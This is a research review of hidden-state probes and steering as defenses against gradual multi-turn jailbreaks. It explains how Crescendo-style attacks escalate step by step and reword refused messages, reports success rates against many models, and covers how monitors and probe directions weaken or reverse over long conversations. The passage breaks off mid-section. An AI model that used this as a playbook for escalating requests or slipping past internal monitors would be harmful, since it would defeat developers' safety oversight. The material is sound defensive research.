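# Hidden-state probes and steering as a defense against gradual multi-turn jailbreaks

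## Gradual jailbreaks and defenses that read a model's internal state

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. A gradual multi-turn jailbreak spreads the attempt over several turns, each made up of a user message and the model's reply. The attacker opens with a harmless question and shifts the topic a little at a time, keeping each message acceptable on its own, so the harmful answer arrives only near the end.

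One family of defenses against these attacks works on the model's internal state. As the conversation grows, software checks some of the numbers the model computes while producing a reply for signs of increasing harmful intent. If the signs are strong enough, it changes those numbers to make the reply harmless. The approach combines two techniques, probes and steering vectors, that researchers developed mostly on single prompts. Work on whole conversations is recent, and most of it uses open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, whose internals anyone can read.

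### The attack pattern

Crescendo is the best-known gradual jailbreak. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) described it in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker needs only an ordinary chat window and starts with a general question related to the real goal. Each later message asks for slightly more and refers to something the model has just written. The last request may not name the harmful content, because the model's own replies already contain most of it. If the model refuses, the attacker deletes the message, rewords it and continues from the same point.

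The same researchers measured what each message contributed to one short attack. The target was Llama 2 70B, and the goal was a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated the chance of compliance by comparing how likely the reply was to open with a word typical of compliance or one typical of refusal. The second message had a 36.2% chance of compliance on its own and a 99.99% chance after the first message. The third message, which asked for the paragraph, reached 99.9% after both earlier messages and 17.3% without the first. When they rewrote the third message to name the swear word openly instead of referring to the model's reply, the chance of compliance fell below 1%, even after both earlier messages. The opening word is a rough proxy for compliance, and the test covered only one model and one mild request. Still, it separates the effect of the earlier messages from the effect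 of a final request that refers to the model's own text, and the attack depends on both.

Conversation length alone does not explain why gradual escalation works better than asking directly. In *SoK*, a survey of 45 multi-turn attack methods, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) sent the same harmful requests in three ways: directly, repeatedly with small rewordings after each refusal, and at the end of a gradual escalation. The success rates were 12%, 18% and 71% on GPT-4o, and 5%, 9% and 44% on Llama 3.3 70B. The conversations with repeated requests were about as long as the escalating ones.

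The second experiment varied the questions that came before the harmful one, and the results differed between models. On Llama 3, the jailbreak succeeded in 82% of cases when the questions rose in severity, 46% when they were all mild, and 48% when they came in random order. On Vicuna 7B, an older and weaker open model, rising and mild questions both succeeded in 96% of cases. Careful escalation seems to matter most when the model has some resistance to jailbreaks.

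A filter that scores each message alone sees little evidence of a gradual jailbreak in any one message. As a harmless example, suppose a publisher's assistant must not reveal the ending of an unreleased novel, and a filter blocks any message that scores above 0.5. The scores are invented.

| Turn | What the user's message does | Score of the message alone | Score of the conversation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
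| 1 | Asks what kind of novel it is | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Asks who the main characters are | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 3 | Asks where each of them is in the last chapter | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 4 | Asks for the previous answer at greater length | 0.03 | 0.90 |

The fourth message would be harmless in almost any other conversation. It is a leak here because of the reply it refers back to, which the filter never scores. A threshold low enough to block this message would also block most ordinary requests to expand on something. Adding up the four scores doesn't help much either, since a long chat with an enthusiastic reader could reach the same total without going near the ending.

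Li and colleagues sort attacks by how much a defender has to observe: one turn, one full session, or several sessions together. Detecting gradual escalation usually requires the full session. A defender can classify the transcript with a separate detector, as Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) do in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, or use the hidden states the model already computes. Neither approach catches an attacker who splits the goal among separate conversations and combines the pieces afterwards, unless the defender can link those conversations.

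### How often these attacks succeed now

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful answer. Its value depends heavily on what counts as an attempt and who judges the answer. In the 2024 tests, which covered 50 harmful tasks, an automated version of Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of runs against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. If a task counts as a success when at least one of ten runs succeeds, the rates rise to 98% and 100%.

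Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of newer models in *MT-JailBench*. They tested several multi-turn attacks using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and tried Crescendo on 21 models with a capped number of exchanges. Crescendo succeeded on 21% of the requests against Claude Haiku 4.5, 25% against GPT-5, 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 63% against Gemini 3 Pro and 87% against Ministral 3 8B. The two Llama 3 models tested appear often in hidden-state research. The 8-billion-parameter version ranked near the middle of the 21, at 58%, and the 70-billion-parameter version was the fifth most vulnerable, at 69%. An attack that combined parts of Crescendo and a rival attack succeeded more often than either on every model except the two Claudes.

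Zhang and colleagues also measured how much attack success rates depend on test conditions. Chain of Attack's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 81.1% to 45.9% when they cut its allowance from 50 exchanges to 10 and limited its retries. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when three judges had to agree that the answer was harmful. Crescendo's success rate was much steadier under both changes. The choice of judge can matter even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks written in less common languages and obtained a 96.0% success rate with keyword matching, but 2.7% with a language model as the judge.

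Crescendo's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. *CoFiBreak* (2026), a paper on a newer attack, tests Crescendo as a baseline and reports a success rate on Claude Opus 4.6 of 10.7% with one attempt and 40.9% with ten. Ten independent attempts at 10.7% each would succeed about 68% of the time, so some requests evidently fail repeatedly while others succeed within a few attempts.

Some models resist multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. In *proprietary problems*, a May 2026 test of 15 closed models, Cisco, which sells AI security products, found success rates of 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks and 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% with single prompts to 24.68% over several turns, but three Amazon Nova models did better in the longer conversations. Some more recent models are considerably more resistant. In July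 2026, the research organization FAR.AI tested four of them for its leaderboard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. That test did not focus on gradual attacks, and it measured whole products, including their safeguards.

### Hidden states, probes and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer of the network reads that vector and adds to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work as two additions:

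x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the vector at position i. The attention step adds information from that position and all earlier ones, and the MLP, a small neural network, then processes each position separately. A hidden state, or activation, is this vector at one layer and one position. In Llama 3 8B it has 4,096 numbers. Because attention covers all earlier text, the hidden state at the end of the fifth message can contain information from the first, but whether it contains the information a defender needs has to be tested.

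A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from hidden states. The simplest is linear:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The vector h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h is a single number that grows as h extends further in the direction of w. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. An input of 0 gives 0.5, and an input of 2 gives about 0.88. To train the probe, researchers collect hidden states from examples they have labeled harmful or benign, then adjust w and b until p is high for the harmful examples and low for the benign ones. A probe can separate these examples almost perfectly and still fail on unfamiliar material. Gradual attacks may be such material, because Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) found in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of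 Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* that they can look benign in the model's internal state.

Arditi and colleagues used an even simpler method to find a direction. They averaged the hidden states for 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. They repeated this at many layers and positions and kept the difference vector that controlled refusal best, called the refusal direction. When they added it to the hidden states of 13 open chat models, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

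*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the refusal direction is distinct from the model's measure of harm, and that the two are clearest at different tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, hidden states group by whether the request is harmful, even when the model goes on to comply. A few tokens later, after the fixed formatting that closes the user's message, they group by whether the model will refuse.

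To test whether the two directions also have different effects, the researchers added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the instruction could cause harm. Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes. Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, although the same push makes a model decline ordinary requests. More recent measurements are consistent with this separation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

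Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong. A detector that monitors the harmfulness signal might therefore catch attacks that one monitoring refusal would miss. The refusal direction would then be more useful for changing the reply. But their evidence comes from single instructions, so it does not show how either direction behaves ten turns into a conversation.

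Changing the reply in this way is called steering:

h' = h + αv

The vector v is the direction, α sets the strength, and h' replaces h in the rest of the computation. To induce refusal, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) adds the vector with a positive α at every token position, including those the model generates. The strength needs tuning because a weak push may do nothing and a strong one can make the text incoherent.

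A detector's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random attack above a random benign case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.6 and two benign conversations score 0.7 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working defense needs one. The false positive rate is the share of benign conversations that the detector flags at that threshold. Some studies count benign turns instead. A detector that flags 1% of benign turns, independently of one another, will flag nearly 10% of ten-turn benign conversations.

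### From a switch to a loop

A refusal vector that is always on makes a model useless, as the yoga example suggests. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, therefore added a switch:

h' = h + f·α·v

The factor f is 1 when the hidden state meets a condition and 0 otherwise. CAST checks the condition by measuring how closely the hidden state lines up with a second vector, extracted from harmful and harmless prompts, and comparing the result with a threshold. On Qwen 1.5 Chat, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 45.8% to 90.7%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 0% to 2.2%.

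The test was fairly easy for the switch because the harmful test prompts covered the same 45 categories of harm as the prompts used to build the condition vector, and the harmless ones came from the same general instruction set. The middle of a gradual attack looks more like the harmless set. Later work has refined the method without changing its basic form. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) replaces the on/off switch with a variable strength, and *GAPS* (Fereidouni and Sajjad, 2026) also selects which of the vector's dimensions to change.

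CAST was built for single prompts, where the work ends with one reply. In a conversation the same parts form a loop:

1. The model processes the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies.
2. The defense reads a hidden state at a chosen layer and token, for example the last token of the newest message.
3. A probe turns it into a score. A snapshot probe uses only the state at that moment; a trajectory probe also uses how the state has moved since earlier turns.
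4. The trigger, a rule such as a threshold on the score, decides whether to intervene.
5. If the trigger fires, the defense adds αv while the model writes its reply. Otherwise the model answers as usual.
6. The reply joins the conversation, the user sends another message, and the process starts again.

The last step creates a problem that single-prompt tests cannot expose. A steered reply becomes part of the text the model reads at the next turn, so it affects the next hidden state and the next score. Steering may also affect later turns more directly. To save time, models usually store results from earlier tokens in a key-value cache, and results computed under steering can stay there after the steering stops. A user with an innocent purpose who meets a sudden refusal has to continue from there, while an attacker using Crescendo can delete the refused message and try another wording, which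 the trigger then has to classify as a new input.

Evaluating any defense of this kind requires checking whether its trigger fires early enough in a gradual attack and does not fire in ordinary conversations on the same subjects. It also requires checking what happens after the trigger fires, both to the current reply and to the turns that follow.

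## What hidden states show as a gradual attack proceeds

A trigger that relies on hidden states needs a signal that strengthens, or at least stays readable, as an attack builds up. Two studies looked for such a signal, and their results seem to conflict. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the same harmful reply looks more benign in a model's hidden states when the input includes more of the preceding conversation. Taken alone, this result implies that a probe would be weakest just when the harmful reply appears. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, found that attacks become easier to distinguish from benign conversations as the turns go by, which would make a probe strongest at about that point.

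### Circuit breakers against Crescendo

Bullwinkel and colleagues started from the failure of a defense. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, had fine-tuned models so that their output breaks down when they begin to write something harmful. The method uses two collections of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful replies. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, harmless questions that merely sound harmful and, for Llama 3, examples of proper refusals. Training reduces two quantities:

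rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h₀, h₁)), on the circuit breaker set

retain loss = ‖h₀ − h₁‖, on the retain set

Here h₀ is the original model's hidden state for a piece of text, and h₁ is the hidden state of the copy in training. The rerouting loss reaches zero when the two are at right angles. Later layers then no longer receive the pattern that the original model would have used to continue the harmful text. The retain loss keeps the hidden states for ordinary text close to the original model's. After this training, the model can respond to a harmful request with a refusal or nonsense. When Bullwinkel and colleagues sent one harmful request directly to a model with circuit breakers, the reply degenerated into repeated fragments.

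Zou and colleagues reported that Llama 3 8B had an average attack success rate of 38.1% without circuit breakers and 3.8% with them, across ten conditions that included the plain harmful request with no attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues then ran an automated version of Crescendo against the same two models, using ten harmful goals, 20 runs per goal, and up to ten turns and ten withdrawn messages per run. Crescendo succeeded in 64.2% of runs without circuit breakers and 54.2% with them.

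The 3.8% and 54.2% rates come from studies with different goals, judges and attack budgets, so it is fairer to compare the change within each study. Circuit breakers removed about 90% of the successes in the first study and about 16% in the second. Rates for single goals in the second study ranged from 7.1% to 94.4%, so the average is sensitive to the choice of goals.

Circuit breakers can also fail against attacks other than gradual escalation. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested them against four jailbreak methods other than Crescendo. The average attack success rate fell from 43.0% to 12.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 63.2% to 50.9% on Qwen 2.5 7B. The Qwen result is about as poor as the one for Crescendo, so some of the gap that Bullwinkel and colleagues set out to explain may reflect a general difficulty with unfamiliar attacks.

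### The same reply with more or less history

To see what the conversation does to the hidden states, Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the final harmful reply fixed and varied the amount of history in front of it. If a conversation has n turns, with user messages p and replies r, the input for a given k is its last k turns:

x(k) = pₙ₋ₖ₊₁, rₙ₋ₖ₊₁, …, pₙ, rₙ

In the four-turn conversation about the unreleased novel, the input with k = 1 is only the request for the previous answer at greater length, followed by the reply that reveals the ending. With k = 2 it also includes the question about the last chapter and its answer, and with k = 4 it is the whole conversation. The researchers feed the model the recorded text, rather than having it write the reply again, and read the hidden states at the tokens of the final reply. Since those tokens are the same each time, any change in their hidden states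 must come from what precedes them.

To score these states, the researchers trained two small neural networks as probes, one for the original Llama 3 8B and one for the version with circuit breakers. They used 2,400 pairs of prompts and replies from the circuit breaker set and 2,400 from the retain set, treating each token of every reply as a separate example. They labeled every token from the circuit breaker set as harmful, including punctuation. Accuracy on held-out tokens was 0.997 and 0.999, respectively.

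Those accuracies probably overstate how well the probes detect harm. The data seems to have been split randomly by token rather than by reply, so parts of the same reply could appear in both training and test data. The harmful and benign sets also differ in source, subject and style, and a probe can use any of these differences to tell them apart. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how far their probes measure the model's own representation of harm and how far they measure some other difference between the training data and Crescendo conversations.

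The researchers applied the probes to five successful Crescendo conversations, which they conducted by hand because the automated judge's definition of success sometimes differed from theirs. In both models, the share of reply tokens classified as harmful tended to fall as k grew, and most of the fall usually came between k = 1 and k = 2. One conversation, about firearms, did not show this early drop, and the researchers suspect the circuit breaker set contained few similar examples. With the full conversation in the input, the tokens of the harmful reply lay closer to the benign training examples than to the harmful ones.

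Three further tests changed what came before the reply:

- **One long message.** The researchers put the entire history into a single user message. The share of harmful tokens was almost the same as in the normal conversation. When the model with circuit breakers wrote a fresh reply to this message, the jailbreak still worked for four of the five goals. The division into turns therefore made little difference to these probes.
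- **Masked replies.** They blocked the final reply's access to the model's earlier replies. In some conversations the share of harmful tokens rose clearly, and in others it hardly moved. The model's own text contributes to the benign appearance in some attacks, while in others the user's messages seem to be enough.
- **A direct request.** They replaced the history with an open request for the harmful content, followed by the same reply. The share of harmful tokens rose substantially in every case.

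Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that no single Crescendo message adds openly harmful context, so the hidden states stay in a benign region from turn to turn. The direct-request test supports this, since the hidden states for the same words look harmful after a direct request but benign after a gradual one.

But input length might also explain these results. The reply looked harmful when the input was short (the direct request or the final turn alone) and benign when it was long. The probes were trained on single exchanges, so a long history of any kind might shift hidden states away from the harmful examples in their training data. Testing the same reply after several turns of unrelated small talk would have separated the two explanations, but the study did not do this.

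### Directions learned from multi-turn attacks

Husieva and Alvarez included a condition of that kind. They used three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) and three automated attack frameworks (Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming). ActorAttack approaches its goal through a network of related characters, and X-Teaming has several AI agents plan and carry out an attack. Each framework made 20 attempts at each of 100 harmful goals, with at most ten turns per attempt. For comparison, the researchers used 100 benign goals, each matched to a harmful one by topic.

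At each turn they gave the target model one of four versions of the conversation:

- **Full context:** everything up to and including the current user message.
- **No context:** the current user message alone.
- **Neutral context:** the original harmful or benign goal, stated openly after a number of harmless filler turns.
- **Compressed context:** the whole conversation so far, joined into one user message.

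Comparing full context with no context measures how much the history adds to the latest message. The neutral version measures the effect of conversation depth alone, and the compressed version isolates the effect of turn boundaries. In all four versions, the researchers read the hidden states after the last user message and before the model replied.

They computed four directions, each a difference between two averages, like the refusal direction.

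| Direction | What it contrasts | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn harmfulness | Harmful and benign goals, each sent alone | Last token of the user's message |
| Depth-matched control | The same goals, each after harmless filler turns | Last token of the user's message |
| Multi-turn harmfulness | Final turns of attacks and of benign conversations | Last token of the user's message |
| Outcome | Final turns of successful and failed attacks | End-of-turn token |

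The paper is inconsistent about which token shows harmfulness becoming more separable. According to the abstract, it is the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message. In the methods section, all three harmfulness directions come from the token just before that marker, and an appendix caption is consistent with this. The methods section is more specific, so the result most likely belongs to the last token of the message itself. The position matters because Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal are clearest at different tokens.

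Separability was weak in early turns and much better in middle and late turns, especially for Crescendo and ActorAttack. Husieva and Alvarez measured it as AUROC and report medians over eight layers in charts without printed values. The multi-turn direction did best overall and was stable across layers. The single-turn direction and the depth-matched control varied more and were less reliable in early layers. AUROC was generally highest with the full conversation, and removing the history or compressing it into one message generally lowered it.

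Part of that rise follows from the design, because the researchers built the multi-turn direction from final turns, so it should fit late turns better than early ones. The benign test cases also make the task easier. The researchers tested the direction on 50 new harmful goals and 50 benign ones, this time without matching them by topic. The benign goals include finding the entrance fee for the Grand Canyon and the reasons for Napoleon's invasion of Russia. A direction that partly tracks dangerous subject matter would also separate these conversations, especially in later turns, when the subject has become clear. A defense would have to distinguish attacks from innocent conversations about the same dangerous subjects, but the test set contains few such innocent conversations.

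The directions also transferred unevenly between attacks. A direction learned from one framework usually worked best on that framework. Crescendo and ActorAttack had the most similar directions. X-Teaming's direction was nearly perpendicular to both, and transfer to and from it was weaker. Husieva and Alvarez infer that different attacks move through different parts of a broader harmfulness subspace. Because transfer is uneven, a probe trained on known attacks may do noticeably worse on a new one.

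The angles between the directions are weaker evidence than the transfer results, because two directions can be far apart and still detect the same thing. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) extracted two directions from the same single prompts in four small instruction-tuned models. One came from the largest values across all the prompt's tokens and the other from the last token. They were about 73 degrees apart (a cosine of roughly 0.3), yet each separated harmful from benign prompts when applied to the other's kind of hidden state, with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99.

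### How both results can hold

The two studies add turns in opposite directions. Bullwinkel and colleagues start from the final reply and add earlier turns, which in a Crescendo attack are increasingly innocent. Husieva and Alvarez start from the opening and add later turns, which come closer to the attack's goal. A signal that responds to the general tone of the input would fall in the first experiment and rise in the second, so opposite results would not contradict each other.

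They also use different measures. Bullwinkel and colleagues count the tokens on the harmful side of a fixed boundary, while AUROC does not depend on one. Suppose a probe has a threshold of 0.5. Early on, it gives two attacks scores of 0.70 and 0.55 and two benign conversations 0.65 and 0.60. Later, the same attacks score 0.40 and 0.30, and the benign conversations 0.20 and 0.10. In this invented example, the share of attacks above the threshold falls from 100% to zero while the AUROC rises from 0.5 to 1. This would happen if a long history lowered all scores and lowered the benign ones more. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not score long benign conversations, so their data cannot show whether it did. If it did, a defender could recover much of the signal by setting a different threshold for long conversations.

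The studies also differ in where they read the hidden state, but the evidence is against explaining their results entirely by reply tokens carrying less information about harm than the user's message. The direct-request test shows that the same probes can classify reply tokens as harmful. Chua and colleagues found something similar with three single-prompt attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. They computed one pair of harmfulness and refusal directions from prompt tokens and another from the first 32 tokens of the reply. An attack that rewrites the request suppressed the harmfulness signal at the prompt, but the signal was strong once the model began its harmful reply. An attack that hides the request in code suppressed both signals at the prompt, with only a moderate recovery in the replies.

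In those cases, harm was easier to detect in the hidden states of the reply. Gradual attacks may behave differently, since Chua and colleagues did not analyze any and derived their reply directions from answers to openly harmful requests. But their result shows that signs of harm do not always disappear from the hidden states once the model starts to comply.

The difference more likely comes from the training data. A probe trained on single prompts tests whether a late turn resembles a blunt harmful request, while a direction fitted to multi-turn attacks tests whether late turns of attacks differ consistently from late turns of benign conversations. Both findings can be true if the information is present but lies in a direction that single prompts do not reveal. The weaker performance of the single-turn direction in the second study fits this explanation. That result is also a reason to check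 whether a direction's meaning changes, or even reverses, as a conversation goes on.

This explanation has limits, because Husieva and Alvarez describe the rise over the turns as strongest for the multi-turn direction, which suggests that it also occurred in other directions. Training on single prompts may therefore weaken a probe without making its score fall during an attack. The two studies also had different results for compression, which barely affected the reply tokens in the first and generally lowered AUROC in the second. They used different models, tokens and measures, so no one has yet isolated the cause of the difference.

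Finally, later requests may simply be more explicit. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) compares successful and failed attacks of equal length and finds that in the successful ones the user's messages are mostly safe at first and become more harmful later. Husieva and Alvarez explain part of their result the same way. This explanation cannot account for the fall that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured, because the text they scored never changed.

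The wording of the latest message does not account for all of the rise either. Husieva and Alvarez found that the latest message alone generally did not separate attacks from benign conversations as well as the full history did. It is still unclear how much a probe gains over a careful reading of the whole transcript, which also becomes more explicit as the attack proceeds. The pattern is unhelpful for an early trigger because separation is weakest in the opening turns, when a warning would give the most lead time.

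### Harmfulness and refusal during an attack

The model still complies even though its hidden states distinguish attacks well by the last turn. Husieva and Alvarez explain this by pointing to the weak alignment between their harmfulness and outcome directions. The harmfulness signal grows more consistent during a gradual attack, and in their view the attack's success depends on a partly separate signal related to refusal, not on suppressing the representation of harm.

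The outcome direction is an imperfect stand-in for refusal. It contrasts successful and failed attacks, and the researchers label a whole conversation by the harmfulness of its last reply. An attack can fail because the model refuses, but also because the model answers vaguely or the attacker loses track of the goal. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues read refusal at the last token of the input, after all the formatting. Husieva and Alvarez instead read the marker that ends the user's message, and in some models more formatting follows that marker before the reply begins. A low cosine with this direction is therefore weaker evidence about refusal than the paper's summary suggests.

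The separation has better support from single prompts. Llorente-Saguer tested versions of small models from which others had removed the refusal direction. Harm could be detected about equally well in these and the normal versions, with AUROC differing by at most 0.003. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the internal harmfulness signal was largely unchanged. On Qwen 2, a detector they built on that signal caught 75% of successful jailbreaks that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught 17.8%.

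The harmfulness and refusal signals are still connected. When Zhao and colleagues shifted the hidden states of harmless requests along the harmfulness direction, the models began to refuse them. How far apart the two directions are also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found them closely aligned around layer 12 and furthest apart between layers 20 and 28. A defense that reads one signal and changes the other would have to choose its layers accordingly.

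Direct measurements of refusal during a conversation are rarer. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the projection of Llama 3 8B's hidden states on the refusal direction. It was 2.35 for harmful requests sent directly, and 0.13, 0.08 and −0.0081 over three turns of an attack. They note that ordinary technical and creative conversations also have low values. A low projection would therefore be a poor trigger for a defense by itself, even if it helps explain why the model complies.

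To close the gap between the two signals, Chua and colleagues developed HARC, which fine-tunes a model so that harmful inputs activate both directions together, at the prompt and in the reply. Across the same four jailbreak methods, HARC lowered the average success rate from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples lowered it to 15.7% and 25.7%, so linking the directions seems to help beyond the effect of extra refusal training.

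The attack that hides requests in code remained the hardest to stop, with success rates of 29% and 34%. Its prompts barely activate either direction, which leaves the training little to strengthen. A defense that detects harmfulness with a probe and then steers toward refusal makes the same link between harmfulness and refusal at inference time, and it has the same weakness when an attack produces only a faint harmfulness signal.

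## Whether an internal direction keeps its meaning through a conversation

A defense normally fits its probe once and applies the same weights at every turn. This works only if the probe's direction means the same thing at turn 20 as at turn 1. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because probes trained on single prompts misclassify the replies in Crescendo attacks. The most detailed test of the assumption concerns a different property, whether an answer is true. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a direction separating true from false answers at the start of a conversation can score false answers above true ones a few turns later.

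### Fitting a direction and scoring it

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions and rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer, then filtered the results by hand. Generic questions covered basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the model's identity, such as whether it is a large language model. Topic questions covered the subject of one conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

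For each question, the researchers supplied "Yes" and "No" separately, as if the model had given each answer. They recorded the hidden state at the answer token, which also showed how the model represents an answer it would not have chosen. They trained a linear probe on 90% of the generic questions to tell true answers from false ones, and held back the rest for testing.

The margin score summarizes how well the probe separates the two answers:

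margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before the sigmoid, qᵢ is a question, aᵢ⁺ is its true answer and aᵢ⁻ is its false answer. The margin is positive when true answers score higher overall and negative when false answers do. The following scores for two questions, A and B, are invented.

| Situation | A, true | A, false | B, true | B, false | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
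| Start of the conversation | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Every score drops by 3 | −1 | −4 | −2 | −4 | 5 |
| The order reverses | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 |

In the second row, the probe would classify all four answers as false because their scores fall below its threshold of zero. The margin stays at 5, so lowering the threshold would fix the probe. In the third row, the false answers score higher than the true ones, so changing the threshold would not help.

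### Opposite day

The first test was a scripted conversation of three turns. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The next two turns are questions with wrong answers, one of which claims that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. The researchers scored held-out science questions with a direction they had fitted without preceding conversation. The separation weakened after the first turn and reversed over the next two. An ethics direction, fitted to yes/no questions about right and wrong, also reversed. Qwen3 14B gave similar but noisier results for both directions.

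Lampinen and colleagues suspect that these directions never tracked truth. Training encourages chat models to answer truthfully, so in ordinary data the true answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give. A probe trained on such data may pick up either whether an answer is true or whether the model is supposed to give it.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolated this ambiguity with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit to report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. With allies, the true answer and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials cannot distinguish them. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B until it always gave rivals the false answer. On rival trials, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth at the final layer, an almost perfect reversal. A probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on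 the same hidden states. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, and its direction may only track a copy of the bit stated in the prompt. Even so, the result shows that a reversed probe does not prove the information is gone.

Lampinen and colleagues applied a similar remedy by refitting the factuality direction on generic questions asked both with and without the opposite-day conversation, so that it had to separate true from false answers in both settings. They used this more robust direction in their main tests on longer conversations.

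### Consciousness and chakras

One of the longer conversations was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. The other was a role play, written by a language model, in which the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The researchers replayed both to Gemma as if Gemma had written the assistant's replies.

The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same in both conversations, while the margin for topic questions became negative. Gemma's hidden states changed in much the same way when it wrote its own replies to nearly the same messages about consciousness. The choice of layer made little difference, since the effect appeared as soon as factuality became readable, around a third of the way through the network, and persisted in later layers. The researchers had also chosen the layer partly by how well the probe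 handled generic questions in these same conversations, which should have favored the probe.

The model's own answers changed too. The table gives their accuracy, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
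| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

After the chakra conversation, the model answered every chakra question wrongly, and the probe ranked those wrong answers as more factual. A monitor that looked for statements the model represents as false would have missed them. Results on generic material were mostly stable, but accuracy on the identity questions fell by more than a quarter in the same conversation.

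Refitting the direction on opposite day had removed one ambiguity, but the direction could still follow something else that usually accompanies truth, such as the answer that suits the model's current role. Two more tests support this reading. In one, two copies of a language model followed a script and argued opposite sides of whether they were conscious, and the factuality scores swung back and forth with the side being played. In the other, the researchers added a turn to the chakra conversation where the user asks for a review and the model criticizes its earlier replies. The topic margin moved most of the way back toward correct answers but did not become positive. Lampinen and colleagues therefore attribute the changes to role play rather than a change in what the model knows.

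Openly fictional material had much less effect. After the model wrote a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun at the user's request, its hidden states for related questions hardly changed. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious shifted them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversation about consciousness did. The content of the text therefore matters less than whether the model has been speaking in the role.

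The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change. The researchers could not tell whether the difference came from size itself or from the small model's weaker handling of long context. Most of the harmfulness studies covered so far used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, between these two sizes.

### One push with opposite effects

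If a direction's meaning can change during a conversation, adding it to the hidden states may also have a different effect late in the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues tested this in an appendix. Their main probe reads the hidden state after the answer, which is too late to influence the answer, so for steering they fitted a new direction at the token just before it. They fitted this direction on the generic questions, with and without opposite day, and it predicts whether the answer will be yes or no.

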